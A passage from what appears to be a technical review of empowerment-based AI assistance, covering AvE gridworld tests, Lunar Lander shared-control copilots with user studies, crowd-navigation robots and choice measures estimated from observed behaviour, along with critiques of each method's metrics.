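Du and colleagues compared AvE with goal inference in a gridworld where a simulated person heads greedily for a goal square. The person cannot move the heavy blocks in the way, but the assistant can push any block into an adjacent open space. The assistant sees the blocks and the person but not the goal. In one scenario, the person starts in a corner, shut in by two blocks. In the other, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals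 and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

The AvE assistant estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, where a state was the positions of the person and the blocks. It assumed only that the person could move into any adjacent free square. Since the person cannot move blocks, any change in the blocks' positions during a rollout would come from the assistant. The goal-inference assistant assigned a probability to each goal on a list of candidates and updated the probabilities after every move the person made. Du and colleagues tested it with a list of every square and with two-candidate lists that either included or omitted the true goal. In response to the reviewers, they also tested the variance proxy. An "oracle" assistant that knew the goal showed the best achievable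 result.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| AvE, counting end states | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
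| AvE, variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

With a short and correct list of goals, goal inference was as reliable as AvE and faster, taking little more than half as many steps in trials that started in the centre. With a long or wrong list, it failed in about half of the trials that started there. The mean steps leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 covers only the half that succeeded. Neither the difference between 50 and 55 percent nor the proxy's single failure in the corner means much with 100 trials.

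In every failure, the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and pushed a block onto the goal square. The person walked up to the block and waited beside it, since no other square was worth going to. The assistant learned nothing from this, so it left the block in place, and both stayed there until time ran out. A better model of the person might treat waiting beside a block as strong evidence about the goal, so part of the failure is due to this version of goal inference rather than the whole approach.

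AvE escapes the trap because a block next to the person reduces the number of squares they can reach. On an open grid, a person with nothing beside them has five possible end states after one step (2.3 bits), while a person with a block on one side has four (2 bits). This gives the assistant a reason to move the block even without knowing that the goal is under it. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that infers goals and switches to empowerment when the person gets stuck. However, the assistant has a reason to move the block because it is close to the person. If the horizon were long enough to reach the whole grid, and there were enough rollouts to find every square, a block anywhere would usually deny the person only the square it stood on, so the assistant would have little reason to clear the goal square in particular.

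The variance proxy was slower than the count in both scenarios. Du and colleagues attribute its one failure to the measure's inaccuracy, which can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal, as the goal-inference assistant did. The result is still reassuring about the proxy, at least in a world without wind.

This test favoured both versions of AvE because the person's goal was a randomly chosen square. A reviewer noted that being able to reach more states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal in both of the paper's experiments, and asked for environments with hazards. Reviewers also found it unclear what part reinforcement learning played in the gridworld and exactly how the goal-inference assistant updated its probabilities. The experiment shows that AvE can rescue a trapped person when goal inference has a bad list of goals, but not how often an assistant's list would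 be that bad in practice.

### What the rollouts cost

Both versions need a simulator that the assistant can set to whichever state it is evaluating and run forward with the person's actions. This is trivial for a board game or a gridworld, but for a kitchen, someone would have to model how each of the person's possible movements affects everything in the room.

The amount of simulation then depends on the horizon and the number of actions. Computing the bonus for a single state with a thousand ten-step rollouts takes 10,000 simulated steps, and a learning assistant must repeat this for every new state it visits. More actions require more simulation because there are more possible sequences. The block world of Salge and colleagues has twelve actions per turn, which gives almost 250,000 five-step sequences, compared with 3,125 in the grid. The count also can't exceed the number of rollouts,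 so 1,000 rollouts cannot produce an estimate above 10 bits, however free the person is.

A short horizon saves computation but ignores anything beyond it. With a one-step horizon, an open field and a small locked room score the same if the walls of the room are more than a step away. A very long horizon also hides differences between positions. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues used to illustrate empowerment, an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from every other, so its true empowerment is 6.6 bits everywhere and gives no reason to prefer one position to another. The designer has to choose a horizon between these extremes, and the right choice depends on how far away the obstacles are.

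The variance proxy needs less computation than counting end states because it doesn't have to find every one. Du and colleagues used only ten rollouts per state when they tested it with real people in the game Lunar Lander. Counting the distinct end states from ten rollouts could have given an estimate of at most 3.3 bits. The variance estimate is noisy, however. If the end points follow a bell curve, a variance calculated from ten of them is typically off by almost half its true value. Du and colleagues acknowledge that sampling needs more computation as the number of actions grows, and they recommend the method for tasks with few actions, such as steadying a utensil or steering a mobility device. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, one of several later papers to use AvE as a baseline, adds that the approach is hard to scale to states with many dimensions and does not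 necessarily help people reach their goals.

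## Using the variance estimate in shared control with real people

Du and colleagues tested the variance estimate with real people in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player tries to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The craft has a main thruster and two side thrusters, the landing site changes every game, and most beginners crash. The game is a common test of *shared control*, in which a person and an assistant steer the same device.

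### One lander, two pilots

At each step, the person chooses one of six actions, which turn the main thruster on or off and fire the left side thruster, the right one or neither. The assistant, called a copilot, can replace this choice with another of the six. It receives the lander's position, speed, tilt, rotation and contact with the ground, along with the person's last 20 actions, but not the position of the flags.

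The copilot's design comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine. The copilot learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and it overrides the person only when the prediction for their action is lower than the prediction for the best action by more than a set margin. During training, it receives reward for landing between the flags. Its input doesn't include the flags, so it has to infer where to land from the person's actions, in effect inferring the goal without a list of possible goals.

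Du and colleagues kept this design and added the variance bonus, calculated from the lander's final positions in ten rollouts per state. The copilot was already rewarded for landing in the right place, so their experiment tests whether adding the bonus improves it, rather than whether empowerment works as the assistant's only objective.

In the gridworld, the person and the assistant had separate bodies, so a rollout could vary the person's moves alone. Here they control one lander with the same six actions, so a rollout measures where the lander could go, whoever steers it. Du and colleagues call this empowerment "coupled", and expect a steadier lander to be easier for the person to control. But the bonus depends only on the lander's state. In a given state, a copilot that ignored every command would get the same bonus as one that obeyed them all, even though it would leave the person with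 zero empowerment. Only the override margin and the reward for landing at a site the copilot can't see make the copilot take the person's commands into account.

### Simulated pilots

Du and colleagues first trained a simulated pilot that could see the flags, then handicapped it in four ways. The Noop pilot does nothing. The Laggy pilot repeats its previous action 85 percent of the time. The Noisy pilot takes a wrong action 30 percent of the time. The Sensor pilot steers left or right depending on where the flags are but never fires the main thruster. For each pilot, they trained one copilot with the bonus and one without it, over 500 games. They paired every copilot with every pilot for 100 games and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table gives each pilot's landing rate with its best-performing copilot.

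| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The Noisy pilot gained most. Without the bonus, it did slightly worse with even its best copilot than it did alone. The Laggy pilot did about equally well with either copilot. For comparison, the pilot with no handicap landed 58.2 percent of the time.

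The Noop result is the most informative about what the bonus does, because a pilot that never acts has no influence to increase and gives the copilot no information about the flags. If the rise from 5.9 to 9.7 percent is more than chance, it must come from the copilot flying better.

### Twenty people at the controls

The user study had 20 participants, aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 games, then played 50 with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. People improve as they play, so Du and colleagues counterbalanced which copilot came first. They didn't tell participants how the two differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot, and they kept learning while the person played.

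Participants landed successfully in 17 percent of games without the bonus and 33 percent with it (standard deviations 9 and 7 points, p < 0.0001). This is a large improvement that the results with the Laggy pilot gave no reason to expect, but participants using the bonus copilot still failed about two-thirds of the time. The study compared the two copilots only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one improved on flying alone. Both copilots were still learning, so the figures partly reflect how quickly each became useful.

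Participants also rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Testing seven statements makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Statement, paraphrased | With the bonus | Without it | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
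| I had enough control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot helped too little | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot got better over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
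| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

Only one difference remained significant after the correction, which was that people found the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. The difference in their sense of control, which the method is meant to increase, was the largest of the seven but was not significant after the correction. With 20 people and a strict correction, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Participants also leaned towards agreeing that even the copilot with the bonus overrode useful commands. In their comments, they described a steadier, slower lander that responded less to the side thrusters. When they compared the two copilots directly, they favoured the one with the bonus, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 and a most common answer of 7.

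### Setting the weight

Du and colleagues tested weights $c_{\text{emp}}$ for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots. A weight of 0.001 worked best, so they used it in the user study. Higher weights made the copilot put more emphasis on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which prevented any landing.

Landing ends the game and, with it, the bonus. If a hovering lander earns a bonus of $b$ at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, hovering indefinitely is worth $b/(1-0.99)=100b$. Landing is worthwhile only if its reward is greater than $100b$, ignoring any penalty for running out of time. The right weight also depends on the units, because $b$ is the weight multiplied by a variance. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance by 10,000, so the weight must be divided by 10,000 to keep the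 bonus the same. We therefore can't use the value 0.001 to choose the weight for a wheelchair or a robot arm.

Crash rates alone can hide a bad setting, because a hovering lander doesn't crash. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020), one copilot for a simulated drone cut a laggy pilot's crash rate from 23.4 to 0.8 percent, but the pilot's success rate fell from 67.6 to 6 percent. That copilot used no empowerment bonus, so excessive stabilisation is a wider problem in shared control. *To the Noise and Back* (2023), which tested another copilot with real people, reports a separate "float" rate for games that end in neither a landing nor a crash.

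A designer can start with a weight of zero on the bonus, then try a small positive weight and raise it tenfold at a time, recording landings, crashes, timeouts and overrides at each setting. If crashes fall while timeouts and overrides climb, the weight is too high. This requires test tasks with known goals, even if the finished assistant won't know them. It also requires suitable test pilots, because the bonus would have looked useless in tests with the Laggy pilot.

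Another possibility is to let the person adjust how much the assistant helps. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people steering a robot arm with a joystick had a dial that set what fraction of each command came from the robot. Someone whose lander won't descend could use such a dial to turn the assistance down, though the assistant's objective would stay the same.

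### Empowerment or stabilisation

Du and colleagues consider it an advantage that the copilot learned to stabilise the lander without being programmed to. But if stability produced the whole gain, a designer could reward stability directly and skip the rollouts.

Schaff and Walter came close to testing stabilisation alone. Their copilot adds a correction to the person's command, and training keeps the corrections as small as possible while holding a general score above a threshold. The score doesn't involve the flags. It penalises crashing, leaving the screen and burning fuel, and an extra term encourages low speed and upright flight. Sixteen people landed about 90 percent of the time with this copilot. It also helped them fly to a floating target, a task it hadn't been trained on.

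The 90 percent is not directly comparable with the 33 percent in the AvE study, because Schaff and Walter used continuously adjustable thrusters and trained their copilot for 100 million steps with simulated pilots that imitated nine real players. Even so, the result shows that a copilot can help people a great deal in this game without estimating their empowerment.

Separating the two explanations would take a third copilot, identical to the one with the variance bonus except that its bonus rewards low speed and level flight, with a weight tuned just as carefully. If people landed as often with it, the variance calculation's only benefit in this game would be that nobody has to define stability. A fourth copilot could send the random commands in its rollouts through its own override rule. Its bonus would then fall whenever it ignored the person, so hovering regardless of commands would earn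 little. The test should also include a target that the lander can reach only by tilting and flying fast, because stability and control conflict there.

More recent work protects the person's influence by limiting when the copilot may act. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a copilot that intervenes only when its action is better than the person's for every possible goal, as judged by an expert system trained in simulation. Eight people played Lunar Lander with it, without knowing which form of assistance they had.

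| | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Timed out | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Copilot that intervenes selectively | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The constantly active copilot crashed least and yet landed at the goal less often than the selective one. Participants felt that their inputs affected the lander about as much with selective help as when they flew alone, and more than with constant help. McMahan and colleagues argue that AvE usually performs worse than goal inference because it doesn't directly help the person reach a goal, but they didn't include it in their experiments. Nor did *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), in which 12 people steered a cursor under five conditions, including the selective copilot and the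 2018 design. How a variance bonus would fare against these methods with real users remains unknown. (Real users have tested an empowerment-based coding assistant, which a later section covers.)

### Interfaces that learn from one-step information

The variance estimate never uses the commands a person actually gives. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, use those commands to train an interface, such as one that turns hand gestures into thruster settings. Nobody tells the interface what the gestures mean or what the person is trying to do. It tries to maximise the mutual information between a command $x_t$ and the change that follows:

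$$I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})) = I(s_t;x_t)+I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t).$$

The second term on the right measures how much the command affects the next state under the person's actual behaviour, so it is a one-step form of effective empowerment. The first term is meant to capture whether the interface is intuitive. Reddy and colleagues assume that a confusing interface makes people's commands more random. Their example is a keyboard with scrambled keys, which gives the typist as much influence over the screen as a normal one but is much harder to use.

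The formula doesn't fully do this, because its two terms add up to $H(x_t)-H(x_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$, in which the penalty for random commands cancels out. On a keyboard, each new letter on the screen reveals which key the person pressed, so the score is just the entropy of the keypresses. Someone pressing the 26 letters at random scores 4.7 bits, while a fluent typist of English scores about 4.2. The measure is more likely to work where confusion also makes commands ineffective, as when a user gets stuck against the edge of a screen.

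Reddy and colleagues did find such cases. They had 12 people steer a cursor with a mouse whose movements the interface rotated by an unknown angle. The interface tried up to 30 angles, for ten short games each, and within half an hour people were moving the cursor almost straight to the target. Across users and angles, the score correlated strongly with performance (a rank correlation of 0.87). The interface usually chose either no rotation or a half turn, which is also easy for people to learn. In a harder test, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 games of training, the lander usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed.

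Reddy and colleagues used 540,000 time steps from earlier studies to check whether the score predicted how well people performed with each interface. It did in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. For the 2018 Lunar Lander copilot, however, the one-step score was strongly negatively correlated with performance. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, which reduced the person's influence over the next moment but kept the lander in the air so the person could influence it later. When they measured the effect of commands on the state up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation became positive.

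They chose the longer interval after seeing this result, so the positive correlation is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance. The reversal still shows that a one-step estimate can rank a helpful copilot below no copilot. Reddy and colleagues consider their method's main limitation to be that a designer has to know beforehand how soon the person's commands should take effect.

### Robots that move among people

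One-step estimates have also found a use in robot navigation, where a person's freedom to take the next step matters in its own right. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to cross a crowd while preserving the empowerment of the people around it. Each person's state $z$ is a map of their surroundings, including where their neighbours are and how they are moving. The person's action $u$ is a velocity. Neural networks then estimate

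$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(u\mid z,z')-\ln \omega(u\mid z)\big],$$

where $\omega$ is the probability of the action given the present map alone, and $q$ is an estimate of its probability given the next map, $z'$, as well. The difference is the information, in nats, that the outcome carries about the action. Training adjusts $\omega$ to make it as large as possible, in keeping with the definition of empowerment. The robot's reward gives this quantity a weight of 0.75, and gives 0.25 to reaching its destination without hitting or crowding anyone.

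In simulation, the empowerment-trained robot took 10.9 seconds to cross, compared with 10.6 for a leading alternative called SARL. The simulated pedestrians took 9.1 seconds with the empowerment-trained robot and 10.7 with SARL. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them, so on this measure the empowerment-trained robot hardly disturbed them. Thirty real people then each controlled one pedestrian in an interactive simulator and rated the robots' social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment-trained robot scored highest. It also moved more smoothly than the others and sometimes waited for people to pass. People might have been just as pleased with a robot trained only to move smoothly and give way, which is the same question that arises in the lander study.

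*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar estimate to evaluate robots instead of training them. The paper tests four navigation methods in 500 simulated crossings each. Pedestrians' estimated empowerment fell as they converged on the centre, recovered as they dispersed, and was lower in larger crowds. The estimate also distinguished some of the methods from one another. It changed gradually as people approached, unlike a standard "discomfort" measure, which registers only close encounters.

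Their estimator differs from the definition in two ways. It fits the action probabilities to the pedestrians' observed behaviour, so it comes closer to effective empowerment, and it predicts a single next state for each action, so it ignores chance. Baddam and colleagues also acknowledge that methods with low success rates can still score well. A collision ends the trial, so the average may include little of the harm that follows. One of the four methods drove in a straight line at constant speed and completed only 5 percent of its crossings. All the pedestrians were simulated, and Baddam and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the score matches what real people think of a robot's behaviour.

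## Estimating choice from observed behaviour

An assistant without a simulator can still record where the person goes. Franzmeyer and colleagues designed assistants to work from such a record. These assistants receive reward for the person's choice, meaning the number or variety of states the person can reach, and none for the person's success. The person in these experiments is always simulated, and the paper calls it the leader. At each step the assistant scores the current state with an estimate $C(s_t)$ of the leader's choice, and it learns by trial and error to maximise

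$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,C(s_t).$$

The assistant's reward gives it no information about the goal, unlike the Lunar Lander copilot's, so the experiments test more directly whether it can be useful without that information.

### From observed moves to a count

The procedure for discrete and entropic choice has four steps:

1. For each position the assistant can occupy, it records how often the leader moves from each place to each other place.
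2. It divides these numbers by the number of visits. The result is a transition matrix $T$, in which row $i$ and column $j$ hold the probability that a leader at $i$ will be at $j$ one step later.
3. It multiplies the matrix by itself to get $T^n$, which holds the same probabilities for $n$ steps later.
4. It takes the row for the leader's present position. The number of non-zero entries is the discrete choice, and the entropy of the row is the entropic choice.

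Take a passage of three cells with a door between the second and the third. The door is open only while the assistant stands on a switch. Suppose the leader goes left half the time and right half the time, and stays where it is whenever a wall or a shut door stops it. After watching for long enough, the assistant has two matrices:

$$T_{\text{shut}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{open}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0&0.5\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

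For simplicity, the last row of the first matrix assumes that a leader beyond a shut door stays in the third cell. Squaring the second matrix gives a first row of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so a leader who starts in the first cell can be in any of the three cells after two steps, and the entropy of the leader's position is 1.5 bits. With the door shut, the first row stays at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 however many times the assistant multiplies the matrix by itself.

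| Horizon | Reachable cells, door shut | Reachable cells, door open | Entropy, door shut | Entropy, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.56 bits |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

With a horizon of one, the assistant has no reason to open the door. Even a leader beside the door can reach two cells in the next step whether it is open or shut. These are the first and third cells if it is open, and the first and second if it is shut.

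Once the assistant has seen each single step, matrix multiplication combines the steps into every possible journey, including ones the leader has never made. On the open grid, this method would find every cell reachable within ten steps, whereas the 1,000 random rollouts described earlier missed more than half of them.

Its weakness is that it treats any step the assistant has never seen as impossible. Suppose the leader is equally likely to make any of five moves from some cell, and the assistant has watched it move from there five times. On average, the record will contain 3.4 of the five moves, and the estimated entropy will be 1.6 bits instead of 2.3. Unfamiliar places therefore look confining, and an assistant that trusted these figures would tend to keep a person where it had watched them most. The assistant in the example also has no data on the open door until it happens to stand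 on the switch while the leader is nearby.

Errors in the opposite direction affect the count more than the entropy. If a faulty sensor records the leader beyond the shut door once in every thousand steps from the second cell, the two-step count rises from 2 to 3, as if the door were open, but the entropy rises only from 1 bit to 1.01.

The record also has to be large. In a ten-by-ten grid, each of the assistant's 100 positions needs its own matrix with 100 rows, and watching each combination of positions 20 times takes at least 200,000 steps. A designer who knows that only the switch matters would need only two matrices, but the method is supposed to work without such knowledge. Multiplying the matrix is also valid only if the leader's next move depends only on its current position. A person who walks to the kitchen for a cup and then returns to the desk breaks this assumption, unless the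 state also records whether they have the cup.

### Separating the leader's choice from the assistant's movements

As noted earlier, an assistant that maximised the entropy of the whole future state could raise its score by moving unpredictably. Leaving the assistant's position out of the calculation removes only part of the problem, because an assistant can also move the person. If a robot pushes a wheelchair to one of eight rooms at random, and the occupant cannot steer, the entropy of the occupant's future position is 3 bits even though the occupant did not choose the room. The entropy would drop to zero if the robot always went to the same room, so an assistant that maximised it would have a reason to keep the occupant's destination unpredictable.

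Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the entropy on everything the assistant does up to the horizon. Writing $A^{R}$ for the assistant's sequence of actions, the measure becomes

$$EC=H(S_{t+n}\mid A^{R},s_t)=H(S_{t+n},A^{R}\mid s_t)-H(A^{R}\mid s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about the state and the assistant's actions, minus the uncertainty about the assistant's actions alone. For the wheelchair, that is 3 bits minus 3 bits, or zero. An observer who knows which way the robot will push also knows which room the occupant will reach, so the occupant has no choice.

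In the matrix version, the assistant assumes that it will stand still for the next $n$ steps. Its own actions then add no randomness, and it can use powers of a single matrix instead of multiplying a different matrix for each position it would pass through.

The drawback is that the estimate ignores any help the assistant would give after moving. If the switch is five steps away, the assistant's present score is the same whether or not it intends to go there. The score rises only when it arrives, and the discount factor determines how much that later rise counts now. After five steps, a factor of 0.7 leaves 17 percent of the rise's value, while a factor of 0.1 leaves 0.001 percent. The horizon controls how far into the leader's future the estimate extends, and the discount factor controls how far ahead the assistant plans its own movements.

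Conditioning does not remove other sources of randomness from the score, including the randomness of the scrambled building. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that the choice measure attributes future states entirely to the person's own actions, which is wrong when a bystander can also influence where the person ends up. Someone who keeps jostling the person could increase the person's estimated choice.

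### Immediate choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues found the longer calculations too expensive for larger environments, so they also defined *immediate choice*, which is the entropy of the leader's next action:

$$IC(s)=-\sum_{a}\pi_H(a\mid s)\log_2 \pi_H(a\mid s).$$

This equals entropic choice with a horizon of one if each action has a certain outcome and no two actions lead to the same next state. The assistant only has to estimate how likely the leader is to take each action, and does not need a matrix.

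The assumption often holds for an agent crossing an open floor, but it fails at obstacles, where an assistant can do most good. Suppose the leader stands at a door and is equally likely to go back, wait or push forward. When the door is open, these actions lead to three different cells, and both the policy and the next state have an entropy of 1.58 bits. When the door is shut, waiting and pushing lead to the same cell, so the entropy of the next state falls to 0.92 bits. Immediate choice, which is the entropy of the policy, stays at 1.58 bits unless the leader notices that the door is shut and stops pushing.

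The short horizon is a limitation even where the assumption holds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* identifies the same limitation in earlier assistive interfaces, which modelled a person's influence over a single time step.

### The door and the dead end

The first experiments used two small gridworlds. In one, a door separates the leader from an apple, and only the assistant can open the door, by standing on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the leader needs no help but the assistant could block the way.

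Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader to reach the apple while the other agent moved at random. This gave the leader a chance to find the door open by accident and learn to walk through it. They then froze the leader's policy and trained the assistant with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. In each test, the leader either got the apple or didn't.

In the first grid, assistants with longer horizons and the higher discount factor walked to the switch and stayed there. Those with short horizons and the lower discount factor did nothing useful, and the leader never got through the door. This fits the arithmetic above, where the door has no value at a horizon of one and walking to the switch has almost no value when the discount factor is low.

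In the second grid, an assistant with a long horizon and the higher discount factor stayed in a distant cell. With a short horizon and the same discount factor, it stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader away from the apple.

The assistant did this because corridors score badly when the horizon is short. If the leader sometimes tries every move, it has five possible positions after one step from the middle of an open floor, three from inside a corridor one cell wide, and two from the closed end. The leader wanted to go to the closed end, but the assistant's measure scored it higher in the open, where it would still have four possible positions with the assistant blocking its way.

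Planning further ahead makes this error worse. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.1 gives a loss three steps away a thousandth of its weight, so it has little reason to prevent that loss. With a factor of 0.7, the loss keeps about a third of its weight, and the assistant benefits from blocking the corridor.

A longer horizon helps because the estimate then includes the cells the leader can reach by coming back out of a dead end. Suppose a room of 20 cells opens onto a dead-end corridor of three, and the horizon is long enough to cross both. A leader at the end of the corridor can reach 22 cells, all but the one the assistant occupies. If the assistant instead stands in the first cell of the corridor and keeps the leader in the room, the leader can reach only the room's 20 cells. Blocking the corridor now lowers the estimate by two cells instead of raising it by two.

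Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend a sufficiently long horizon and a high discount factor, a combination that worked in both grids. But how long the horizon must be depends on the building. A person at the end of a 30-cell corridor has 13 possible positions after 12 steps, compared with 313 in the open, so the assistant that behaved well in the small grid would again have a reason to stand in the person's way. A person may also have good reasons to go somewhere confined, such as a lift or a bathroom. An assistant that knew the person's goal would not stand in their way at any horizon.

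Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour in both grids. This is some evidence for the approximation, but such simple layouts offer few situations in which the two measures could differ.

### AvE in the same grids

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE in both grids over a wider range of horizons. It opened the door only with horizons from 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. Choice also depended on its settings, but it worked in both grids with a long horizon and a high discount factor, which a designer might try first.

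Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the inconsistency comes from the proxy AvE uses for empowerment. This is plausible, given the faults of the variance described earlier, but the comparison can't confirm it because AvE also simulates the person moving at random, while choice is estimated from the leader's actual behaviour. Replacing the variance with a count of end states in AvE's random rollouts would show how much of the difference comes from the proxy.

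The two methods were also compared only on these two grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues left AvE out of the larger experiments because it needs a simulator and too much computation. That is a fair practical objection, but it means the paper doesn't show how the two methods compare on anything harder.

### Foraging, tag and sharing resources

The next test used level-based foraging, a standard game in which two agents collect an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair of agents with a shared reward, kept one as the leader, and froze its policy. They then trained a new assistant from scratch, rewarding it for increasing the leader's immediate choice but not for collecting apples.

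The leader collected nearly as many apples with this assistant as with one trained on the true reward, and far more than with one that moved at random. The leader's immediate choice and success rose together during training. This is a better result than those from the grids, because collecting an apple takes close coordination and an assistant that only kept out of the way would achieve nothing. But the leader had already learned to work with a partner, so the experiment doesn't show that maximising choice would help someone who had never had an assistant and didn't expect one.

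In the tag game, pursuers try to catch the leader while three assistants try to protect it. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the assistants maximised the leader's immediate choice than when they were trained directly to prevent captures.

The supervised assistants must have learned imperfectly, because an assistant that learned perfectly from the true reward could not do worse than any other. Their results therefore don't show that choice is a better objective here than the true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the supervised assistants learned less well because they received a penalty only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the leader's immediate choice gave the other assistants feedback at every step. If so, choice was useful as a training signal, and a supervised assistant with more frequent feedback, such as a reward for the distance between leader and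 pursuer, might have done as well.

The set-up also made protection easier than usual. Neither the leader nor the pursuers could perceive the assistants, so the pursuers never learned to go round them.

In another task, which involved sharing resources, the leader's failure rate was 0.079 with the choice-maximising assistant, 0.336 with a random one and 0.081 with a supervised one. The choice-maximising assistant therefore cut failures by about three-quarters compared with the random one, and did about as well as the supervised one.

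The two most impressive results, in foraging and tag, however, provide little evidence about estimating choice from behaviour, because the program read the action probabilities directly from the leader's neural network. Franzmeyer and colleagues did this to keep estimation errors from affecting the comparison, which is reasonable for testing whether immediate choice makes a good reward. But an assistant helping a person would have to infer the probabilities from a few actions in each situation, and the earlier example with five observations shows how far off the estimate could be.

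No people took part in any of these experiments. The leaders had fixed policies, so they could not get annoyed with an assistant, learn to rely on it or change their minds about what they wanted.

### Why an uncertain person can appear free

Immediate choice is high whenever a person's next action is hard to predict. This can happen because the person has many good options, but also because the person does not know what to do.

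A person at a junction wants the exit on the left. With a sign on the wall, they go left 97 percent of the time, and their immediate choice is 0.19 bits. Without the sign they have to guess, and it rises to 1 bit. An assistant that maximised immediate choice would therefore take the sign down. Discrete choice, the count of reachable rooms, is two in both cases, so an assistant that maximised it would at least be indifferent to the sign.

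Immediate choice is higher when a person's actions are more random, but Reddy and colleagues took the same randomness as a sign of a confusing interface. Neither interpretation is right in general, because the entropy of someone's actions doesn't show what causes it.

Estimated choice can also fall when a person strongly prefers one option. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader takes better actions more often. In a common version of this model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is its value to the leader. If three doors each lead to something worth 1, the leader picks each a third of the time and has 1.58 bits of immediate choice. If the assistant raises the value behind one door to 5, the leader takes that door 96 percent of the time, and immediate choice falls to 0.26 bits. The assistant's reward drops by more than four-fifths, even though it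 has made the leader better off and taken nothing away. Making all three doors equally bad would restore the reward to 1.58 bits.

Entropic choice over a longer horizon has the same problem when it is estimated from the person's actual behaviour. Someone who reaches their destination and sits down has almost no variety in their future positions, so the assistant gains nothing when they arrive.

The tag game's design avoided these problems. A leader with a pursuer close behind probably has only one good direction to run, while a leader whose pursuers are far away can go almost anywhere, so unpredictable movement is a fair sign of safety in this game. Since the leader could not perceive the assistants, they could not confuse it and could raise its immediate choice mainly by keeping the pursuers away. An assistant in a home could also raise a person's immediate choice by hiding things, withholding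 information or interrupting.

One remedy is to calculate choice for an imaginary person who picks every action equally often, as Yang and colleagues do when they use discrete and entropic choice as rewards for their own assistants. The score then depends only on the surroundings, not on the person's confusion or habits. But the assistant again has to know which actions the person can take and simulate what each would do, which removes the main advantage of estimating choice from observation. The remedy doesn't work for immediate choice, because the entropy of a policy that picks each of five actions equally often is 2.32 bits in every state, so the assistant gains nothing by acting.

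## Learning the estimate with contrastive successor representations

An assistant that records both what the person does and where they go can learn to estimate effective empowerment without a simulator. Myers and colleagues' method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains neural networks to match moments with the futures that followed them, once given the person's action and once without it. The more the action improves the matching, the higher the estimate.

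### A future state at a random distance

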